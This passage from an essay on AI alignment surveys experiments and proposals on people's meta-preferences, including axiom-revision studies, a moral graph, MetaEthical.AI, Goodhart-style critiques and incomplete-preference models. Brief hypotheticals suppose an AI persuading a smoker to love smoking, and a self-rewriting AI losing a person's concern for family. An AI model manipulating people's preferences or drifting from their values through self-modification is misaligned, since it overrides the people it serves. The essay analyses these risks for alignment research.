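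Across all six axioms, people changed their gambles in 47% of 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left 37% unresolved. With the opposite rules, they changed their gambles in only 20% of 124 conflicts and dropped the rule in 35%. So people who resolved a conflict usually kept the sensible rules and dropped the opposite ones. Some of those who left conflicts unresolved may just have been tired. In a version that charged participants $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

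This is close to a step that Armstrong suggested adding to his procedure, in which a person hears a contradiction explained and gives a verdict. The experiment suggests that many people would give one. However, a verdict in favor of consistency often leaves open which preference to give up, as it does with the circular preferences among ice cream flavors.

### Whether the verdicts depend on the question

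Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, using only the independence axiom and its opposite. This time 75% accepted the axiom and 25% its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed their gambles in 31% of cases, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. These revisions therefore gave no sign that people found the axiom more compelling than its opposite once they had accepted a rule.

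Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit the axiom as to drop it, 36% to 17%. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Some people may have deferred to the rule instead of seeing their choices as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck are cautious about this correlation and mention another explanation, that people use rules to help with difficult choices. One participant reported switching exactly the choices that had been most troubling. If that explanation is right, a meta-preference settles a conflict mainly where the preferences it applies to are weak.

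Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and found that people clearly preferred every axiom to its opposite. But once the analysis accounted for each person answering many questions, people revised toward an axiom significantly more than toward its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the one about picking A from a smaller set. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people find violations of the more complex axioms harder to recognize.

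Their finding is weaker for the rule about making the same choice every time. People changed their gambles to fit that rule in 79% of conflicts, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite, too few for a useful comparison. Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about smaller sets in a new online experiment with 451 Americans. It confirmed all three main results, with smaller effects.

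Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, made larger changes to the design. They removed the opposite and meaningless rules, which may have made the axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants". Participants could revise all their choices about an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it. The gambles also gave people an understandable reason to break the axioms, as in this example:

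| Chance | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Each gamble has a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%, so the first dominates the second. However, anyone who takes the first has a 20% chance of winning nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates that regret might knowingly take the second.

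Among 237 people in a Bonn laboratory, acceptance of the four axioms ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence, the closest of the four to Savage's principle. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the axiom, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting it and kept breaking it. Of the violations that fit one of these descriptions, about 70% were intentional. They could classify about half the participants. Of those, 52% intentionally broke at least one axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 24% never broke any.

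The gambles partly explain these results, since Herweg and colleagues chose them to make violations attractive. Even so, acceptance of branch independence fell from 82% to 40% when the design changed, though the participants and the explanations of the rule also differed. Armstrong wanted to judge how firm a verdict is by whether it stays the same when the wording or the order of the evidence changes. Verdicts on branch independence don't pass that test, at least for groups of people.

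People also violated transitivity intentionally more often than by mistake. This matters more for the agenda, because the least-squares fit removes circular preferences even if someone has thought about hers and wants to keep them. As with Armstrong's apples and oranges, the description of her options may have left something out, in this case the regret she expects to feel. Her refusal to change her preferences would then be useful evidence, which a procedure would lose by treating it as a mistake.

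Showing people their own conflicting choices may work better than asking them about abstract rules. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked people about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them which of their choices conflicted, and let them reconsider. Herweg and colleagues report that, on average, people moved toward the axioms. Savage's arguments seem less effective, since Bayle and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which people kept violating independence after reading those arguments.

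People can also become more consistent without any rules. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants who faced the same choices repeatedly broke most axioms less often in the last round than in the first, though the share who violated independence fell only from 32% to 25%. Some of the revisions in the other experiments might therefore come from looking at the gambles a second time rather than from a meta-preference.

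### Judging which value is wiser

Gambles involve little of what people care about most. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, studied moral conflicts with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation. They asked each participant how a chatbot should respond to one of three messages. In these messages, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

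GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what she would pay attention to in responding. If she answered with a slogan, it might ask about a time she had lived by the value behind the slogan, or about someone she admired for it. It then wrote a "values card" listing what she attends to, which she could edit until she was satisfied. For the abortion question, one person's card might be about helping the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another's about finding people with more life experience who could give her perspective. In the end, 97% of participants had a card.

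To compare the values, each participant read three stories, written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that situation. The new value may clarify what really mattered about the old one, or balance the old one against something else that matters. If most participants agreed that a change was wiser, an arrow connected the two values for that kind of situation.

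The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for a situation, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value ranks high if arrows lead to it from other values that rank high, so comparisons that didn't include it can also raise its rank.

The moral graph combines many people's judgments, whereas Armstrong wants to synthesize one person's preferences. No participant ranked all 85 values. An arrow means that most of the people who judged a story agreed, so the graph could be free of circles even if many participants' own judgments were circular. It could also contain circles even if every participant were consistent, as often happens with majority votes.

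Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, reports that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. The graph contained one small cycle, and the method left out the roughly 4% of conflicts it couldn't resolve.

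The 89% figure is the closest to a meta-preference, since it concerns how a person's own value should rank against others. Klingefjord and colleagues also describe it as people endorsing the wiser value over their own. That goes too far, because someone can think a ranking is fair without changing her mind, just as a losing candidate may think an election was fair.

The shortage of circles is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Connecting 85 values into one piece without making a loop takes 84 arrows, so if the graph is a single piece, only 16 arrows remain to close loops. A loop is a circle, and therefore a contradiction, only if all its arrows point the same way around. If the arrows pointed in random directions, this would happen in a quarter of triangles and less often in longer loops, so there might still be only a few circles.

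The main weakness is the stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to determine how far a convincing story can sway people. Nielsen and Rehbeck's controls suggest a test in which GPT-4 writes an equally persuasive story about someone moving in the opposite direction, and researchers see whether people call that wiser too. If they often did, the arrows would reflect the stories more than people's values.

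There is some evidence that the ranking picks out relevant experience. In the abortion case, a value called "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among women who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more participants' judgments came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when Klingefjord and colleagues just counted votes. This is only one value, though, and only 22% of the 60 conversations with these women produced it.

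Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the moral graph for later work. Klingefjord, in *Wise AI*, raised $5,550 toward adapting an open model using synthetic data, and the Meaning Alignment Institute listed a large synthetic moral graph among its active projects. A synthetic graph could be useful for training, but it can't provide new evidence about people's meta-preferences if a model makes the judgments. In June 2025 the institute published a different proposal, an economic mechanism for a world with very advanced AI.

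### How much of a meta-preference a procedure could use

People have wishes about their own preferences, at least in that they express them when asked and sometimes act on them. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, most people chose to let a rule make a choice for them, and many later changed their gambles to match the rule. This is better evidence than Armstrong's ranking, where he identified his meta-preferences only afterward, or the moral graph, where people judged fictional characters.

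These wishes are less useful for settling particular conflicts. Armstrong disliked circular preferences, so he knew that something in his list had to change, but not which film to move. The moral graph does record judgments about which value should give way, but they come from many people and depend on persuasive stories. The smoker's wish that her craving count for less is more specific than any wish about consistency, and neither the gambles nor the values cards tested a wish like hers.

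Armstrong's procedure also requires the strength of each wish. Nielsen and Rehbeck came closest to measuring this when they asked participants to rank the axioms and say what they would pay for the chance to revise their choices. Researchers could ask the smoker how much less her craving should count, then ask again two weeks later in different words. If her answers ranged from a tenth to a half, the two cuts in the invented example at the start, she would have a real meta-preference, but it wouldn't determine whether she should smoke.

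## Designs that use meta-preferences differently or keep the gaps

Armstrong's agenda uses meta-preferences to raise and lower other weights as it builds a single utility function, so every meta-preference needs a strength. Other designs use meta-preferences differently or never produce a single function. Armstrong knows that human preferences look nothing like a utility function, but he gives two practical reasons for producing one anyway.

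One reason to use a utility function is stability. An AI that can rewrite its own goals will judge each possible rewrite by its current utility function. A successor with a different goal will usually do worse by that function, so the AI has a reason to leave its goal alone. An AI with circular preferences among three futures lacks this reason, because whichever one its successor would bring about, it prefers another. Armstrong claims only that utility functions seem much more stable than other kinds of goals. He expects human preferences to stop changing before long, and he would rather start with a stable synthesis than let an unstable one change until it happens to become stable.

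His other reason is that a utility function is easier to move from one agent or situation to another. However, the formula is easier to move than its meaning. One reader of the agenda asked what the function takes as input, and whether that includes the AI's own internal state. Another pointed out that the AI would have to connect the function to its own model of the world, which adds a second symbol grounding problem to the human one. The function therefore moves easily only between agents that describe the world in the same way.

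A third reader agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but doubted that it should produce a utility function. The reader imagined building a robot that accepts correction, using a detector that scores ways of making decisions. Because a utility function scores states of the world instead, the designers would have to translate between the two, and each translation could introduce errors unless the robot predicts the world extremely well. The reader conceded that going through a utility function might be what keeps a goal stable as the robot gets smarter.

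### A specification written as a program

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI also produces a goal for an AI, but it uses a person's higher-order preferences to choose among her possible futures. Ku introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. Combined with the outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

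1. For each brain, find the decision algorithm that it implements, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. Translating a brain state into the algorithm's terms and then running the algorithm has to give the same result as running the brain and then translating. Among the algorithms that pass, favor those that compress the brain's workings the most, explain as much as possible, have coherent probabilities, and act sensibly on their own preferences, including the higher-order ones.
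2. Work out what the algorithm's symbols refer to. The simplest refer to the person's own sensations, and the others are logical and causal combinations of these, such as "the cause of this and that sensation".
3. Simulate every way the person could continue from here, and combine the utility functions that she ends up with. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if its decisions about what to value satisfy her own higher-order standards, and if little else has changed her values.
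4. Restate each person's combined function in terms of events in the world, and look for a compromise between everybody's functions, something like their center of gravity.

In one of the smoker's continuations, she thinks about her habit and stops wanting cigarettes because her own standards favor that. In another, a head injury removes the craving. She has the same attitude to cigarettes in both, but the first counts for more because the change came from her standards.

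Ku had tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, which is closer to Armstrong's approach of reweighting preferences. Ku gave this up because the brain seemed too messy for anything but simulating many continuations. That was a judgment rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that a person's wishes about her values may not come in a form that a rule can apply.

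Step 1 also needs a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behavior fits many pairs of wants and errors, and Armstrong later argued that the same is true of an algorithm without labels. Ku's criteria choose between the labelings, partly by preferring those that make the person look rational. Someone has to decide how much compression to give up for a more rational-looking person, and that choice could determine whether the program classifies the smoker's craving as a want or an error.

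Readers asked Ku how to recognize an unwanted change in values, since people may disagree about whether a preference is a bias or a taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards, so changes caused by noise or mere association would count as distortions. This gives MetaEthical.AI some protection against the drift in Armstrong's story, where a man who wants to be more compassionate ends up valuing rocks as much as people, but only if the man's higher-order standards object to that result.

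Another reader worried about people whose social position makes them want to protect their moral views from further reflection. In the discussion of a 2021 talk, *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, Ku replied that conscious desires and everyday moral views don't matter much unless they are endorsed by the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. This is almost the opposite of Armstrong's agenda, in which a strong love for a particular person can survive a vague principle against it. If Ku is wrong about which standards people implicitly use, the procedure could discard what they care about most.

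The specification is executable only in a limited sense. Ku wrote it in setlX, a programming language based on set theory, so a compiler can check it for bugs and anyone can run its smaller procedures. Ku said that the only uncomputable part was Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace. This was in reply to a reader who expected to find functions that nobody knows how to compute, such as the one that maps a brain to its rational self's values. The rest could run in principle, but the time needed might be, in Ku's words, "super-duper exponentially exponential". Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones on simple cases. Nobody has a complete causal model of a human brain, so nobody has used the program to work out a person's values.

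Writing the theory as code makes its mistakes easier to find. One reader noticed that the procedure ranked outcomes without specifying how much better one was than another, so it couldn't choose between a middling outcome and a gamble with equal odds of the best and the worst. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles instead. The same reader pointed out that merging two outcomes that everybody agrees are the same changes the compromise. Ku replied that this version takes the list of outcomes as given. Armstrong's least-squares rule has a similar fault, since splitting one world into near-copies can change how two others compare.

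### Modeling people as they want to be modeled

Ku treats preferences as something real in the brain. A commenter on the 2021 talk thought preferences exist only in a model of the person. Ku replied that a physical state that plays the right role is a real desire.

The commenter asked what playing the right role means, and compared the brain to a thermostat, a metal spring that opens or closes a switch. We can't tell whether the thermostat keeps a room warm or cool until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Likewise, a brain's desires depend partly on what the brain is connected to. Ku answered that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensations, and that a brain state refers to something in the outside world when that reading better explains the brain's workings and behavior. The commenter then asked for whom the explanation was better. A being that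 knew the position of every particle in someone's brain, and could calculate what happens next, could predict which button she will press without mentioning her wants.

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has developed the view that preferences belong to models. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* describes three things we might mean by saying that a smoker wants to quit. She might take a pill that would stop her smoking, she might have feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit, or she might try to change a powerful AI's code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner thinks that these share no essence, only a pattern that we use to predict and describe people.

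The three signs can also conflict. Someone may talk constantly about quitting and still refuse the pill. Armstrong's procedure needs one number for how strongly she wants her craving to count for less, and that number would depend on which sign we measured.

Steiner's series of posts *Reducing Goodhart* applies this view to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people optimize for it. Several models of a person can fit the same physical facts, and Steiner doesn't treat any one of them as correct. The danger is then that an AI makes the world extremely good according to one model and terrible according to the others. The usual worry instead assumes that a person has true values, and that an AI will learn a slightly wrong version of them and pursue it into situations where it no longer matches them.

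The last post in the series, *Goodhart*, concludes that an AI should model people the way they want to be modeled. It would behave badly if it modeled them in ways they objected to, settled disagreements between models in ways they disliked, or pushed the world into a state where it no longer made sense to describe them as having preferences. Armstrong accepts the starting point. When a commenter on his agenda said that the utility function exists only in the AI's model of the person, he replied that this was one reason he spoke of constructing it rather than learning it. Steiner says that many of the ideas are Armstrong's, but is more interested in new methods that could learn the whole structure of a model of a person than in building imperfect models with current tools.

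This proposal is circular, because an AI needs some model of a person to find out how she wants to be modeled. Steiner accepts the circularity, but the process can have more than one stable result. Suppose an AI starts with a model that treats the smoker's craving as a malfunction and her complaints as sincere. Under this model, she wants the AI to discount the craving, which the model already does. Another AI starts with a model in which she wants to smoke and complains out of politeness. Under that model, she has no objection to being modeled that way. Nothing in her behavior forces either AI to switch, so the designers' choice of starting model could determine what the AI concludes she wants.

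Steiner prefers to picture a person following her meta-preferences as water running downhill. The water might collect in a nearby lake, where she is still recognizable but a little more consistent, or run on to the ocean, where people with very different values all end up alike. Steiner admits that people may change in sudden jumps, which makes it harder to say what counts as nearby.

The series evaluates existing designs rather than offering a finished one. It judges them by whether they respect many kinds of human values, let people express meta-preferences, and avoid pushing the world far from familiar conditions. Methods that limit an AI's side effects, for instance, do well on the last criterion but let people adjust only a few settings. Steiner thinks it is hard to leave meta-preferences to a separate component, because people can have preferences about how the whole AI works. One problem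 Steiner lists as unsolved is how to turn higher-order preferences into changes in the learning procedure, a step Armstrong handles by adjusting weights.

### Meta-preferences as limits on what an AI may do

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences to determine which policies an AI may consider, rather than to adjust anything. The AI estimates a person's well-being and tries to increase it. Kanwal and Tran describe an interaction as a trajectory τ, which records the state of the world, the person's preferences θ, her beliefs and the AI's actions at each moment up to a final time T. The AI can change her preferences, so a policy that pleases her by altering them needs some limit.

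One limit is reflective endorsement, which requires that she not be too unhappy with what happened when she looks back on it at the end:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

D_refl measures her dissatisfaction with the trajectory, judged by her preferences θ_T at time T. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available change to what happened. The designers allow dissatisfaction up to the tolerance ε_refl.

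Suppose one plan gives the smoker an estimated well-being of 10 and a later dissatisfaction of 3, and another gives her 7 and 1. If dissatisfaction were subtracted from well-being, the first plan would win by 7 to 6. A tolerance of 2 for dissatisfaction rules out the first plan, and would do so even if its estimated well-being were 100. This protects her if the AI greatly overestimates some benefit. It also makes the choice of tolerance very important, because a plan with a dissatisfaction of 1.9 is allowed and an otherwise similar one with 2.1 isn't.

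If reflective endorsement were the only requirement, an AI could meet it by persuading the smoker to love smoking, since at time T she would look back with no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how much the AI can influence her preferences. They compare her expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention, and cap both the total difference over time and the difference at any moment. Their other limits concern conflict between her short-term wants and longer-term commitments, errors in her beliefs, and keeping her options open when the AI is unsure what she wants.

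These limits can conflict. Kanwal and Tran report from earlier research that correcting students' mistaken beliefs about learning changed their preferences about education, so an AI that reduces someone's errors may also reach the limit on how much it is allowed to influence her. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, including the smoker's, because leaving the person alone preserves the harm. There may be no policy that satisfies all the limits at once.

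Kanwal and Tran also use "meta-preference" in a different sense from Armstrong. His meta-preferences come from the person, while they propose theirs for everyone, as normative choices that they don't consider uniquely correct. The smoker's own view of her craving still counts in the estimate of her well-being, in the limit on conflict between her wants and her commitments, and in her verdict at time T, which may be quite different if T is next week rather than in twenty years. Kanwal and Tran ran no experiment or simulation. They present the formulas as a sketch and leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, where to set the tolerances and what the baseline should be.

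### Values that can't be compared

All these designs still give an AI a single ranking or score to pursue, even if they limit how it may do so. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the single score. They argue that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other, and that a rational agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility. They would instead align an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. This gives up Armstrong's goal of working out one person's overall values.

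In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) still aim to learn one person's preferences but represent them with several utility functions instead of one. If one of two options is better on all of them, she prefers it. Otherwise she can't compare the two.

In their example, each option is a number and a simulated person has two hidden utilities. Three of the options score as follows:

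| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

Offered 2.8 and 6.8, she picks 6.8, which is better on both utilities. Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because each is better on one. From 100 such choices among 60 options, a statistical method called a Gaussian process recovered the order of the scores on both utilities, but not how far apart they were. The method therefore avoids the problem of finding a common scale, which caused so much trouble when Armstrong tried to add preferences up. But the example uses invented data. The person never made a mistake, and the designers knew that she had two utilities, whereas the number of a real person's values isn't known in advance.

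Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. Suppose a woman can stay near her parents or take a job abroad. She scores staying 10 for family and 0 for work, and the job 0 for family and 10 for work. If she found them equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly nicer house near her parents, should make her prefer it. If she can't compare them, she still can't after the improvement, because staying now scores 10.1 for family and 0.1 for work, which is still better than the job only on family.

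Most of the procedures discussed so far lose this distinction. If researchers force her to choose, she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and a fitted utility function will give them nearly equal scores. An AI that uses those scores will send her abroad, or keep her at home, for a slightly nicer house. The moral graph that Klingefjord and colleagues built partly avoids this because it leaves most pairs of values without an arrow.

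Benavoli and colleagues focus on how forced answers affect an AI's willingness to defer. In their model, adapted from earlier work, a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let the person decide. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to her, doing nothing is worth 0, and she judges correctly 80% of the time. On average, carrying out the plan is worth 0, while letting her decide is worth 0.6 because she usually allows a good plan and blocks a bad one. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 2, deferring would be worth only 1.6, so it would act without asking. If she seemed to choose at random, deferring would be worth 0 even to an uncertain robot.

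A person who has to choose between things she can't compare will seem to choose at random. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she appears irrational to the robot, although she has made no mistake, and conclude that people should be able to answer that two options are incomparable. This would be an easy change to how developers collect human judgments. Khan and colleagues' experiment, in which a neutral answer removed an apparent ranking of human lives, suggests that the change would matter for language models too.

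They also depart from ordinary utility functions on shutdown. In their proposal, an instruction to shut down has strict priority over the robot's other tasks. If the instruction only had a weight, however large, a big enough gain on another task could outweigh it.

### Whether the gaps can last

A preference with gaps still needs a rule for choosing. Benavoli and colleagues describe two. One rejects an option only if another is better on every utility, and the other keeps only options that come out on top for at least one utility. They agree when there are just two options, but not when there are more. Suppose the woman choosing between her parents and the job abroad can also move to either of two nearby cities:

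| Option | Family | Work | Sum | Not beaten on both | Best on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near her parents | 10 | 0 | 10 | Kept | Kept |
| Go abroad | 0 | 10 | 10 | Kept | Kept |
| Pleasant nearby city | 6 | 6 | **12** | Kept | Rejected |
| Dull nearby city | 5 | 5 | 10 | Rejected | Rejected |

The first rule keeps both extremes and the compromise that Armstrong's sum would choose, leaving somebody else to choose among them, while the second rule rejects the compromise.

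Armstrong's stability argument is strong here. Suppose an AI acts for her by the first rule and can rewrite itself. A successor that cared only about her work would send her abroad. No alternative is better on both scores, so the rule allows the rewrite, and the successor would have no reason to change back. The AI would have lost her concern for her family without ever doing anything its preferences ruled out.

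The AI could also end up worse off through smaller steps. It could give up the nicer house near her parents for the job abroad, then give up the job for the plain house, which is worse than the nicer house on both scores. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. But once it has chosen the job abroad over the nicer house, it will refuse to swap the job for the plain house, as if the job were better, so its earlier choice has filled in part of the gap.

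An AI could also have a rule that it must leave gaps for the person to close. This rule would be a meta-preference used as a limit, much as Kanwal and Tran use theirs, and it would also have to survive the AI's rewriting. Armstrong could fairly object that the stability problem then returns one level up. But synthesizing a utility function also requires arbitrary choices, such as the convention of giving unconnected groups of outcomes equal averages, and these are made at the start, when the person knows least about their consequences.

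A commenter in an online discussion of circular preferences gave a simpler defense of consistency. A consistent ordering only has to rank possible worlds, so if some world seems acceptable, we can put it at the top. Given unlimited power, a consistent system can therefore achieve any acceptable outcome that another system can. This is correct, but it assumes we know which worlds to put at the top.

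Suppose one world is worth 10 to a person, a thousand others are worth 0, and an AI's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. An AI that picks the world with the highest estimate will choose a worthless one nearly nine times out of ten, because with so many worlds, a few will be greatly overestimated. The commenter's opponent made this kind of objection and proposed a "humble" AI that would leave more of the choice to others. The commenter replied that a consistent ordering could also value other people's power to choose. That is true, but the AI would have to estimate that value too, and its estimate could also be wrong.

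The humble AI would make changes that somebody wanted and nobody opposed, and would otherwise mostly protect what a majority preferred to keep. Its inventor admitted that it would leave an established tyrant in place. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar difficulty with an earlier proposal, which lets an AI do only what is at least as good as inaction according to every version of a person's changing preferences. Often, little besides inaction would pass that test.

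Another participant asked what the humble AI would do if it found $100 on the ground. Giving the money to Alice and giving it to Bob would both be improvements, and the AI's rules don't determine which to choose. To decide, it has to weigh one person against the other, which amounts to having a joint utility function. If the universe contains many resources that only an AI can collect, the choice of weights could determine most of the future.

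The same is true of one person's family and work. An AI that keeps the gap can ask her which she wants when the choice comes up, and she may know more by then. This works for a few large decisions that can wait. A powerful AI would also make many decisions she never hears about, and in each it would have to trade one of her values against another or do nothing.
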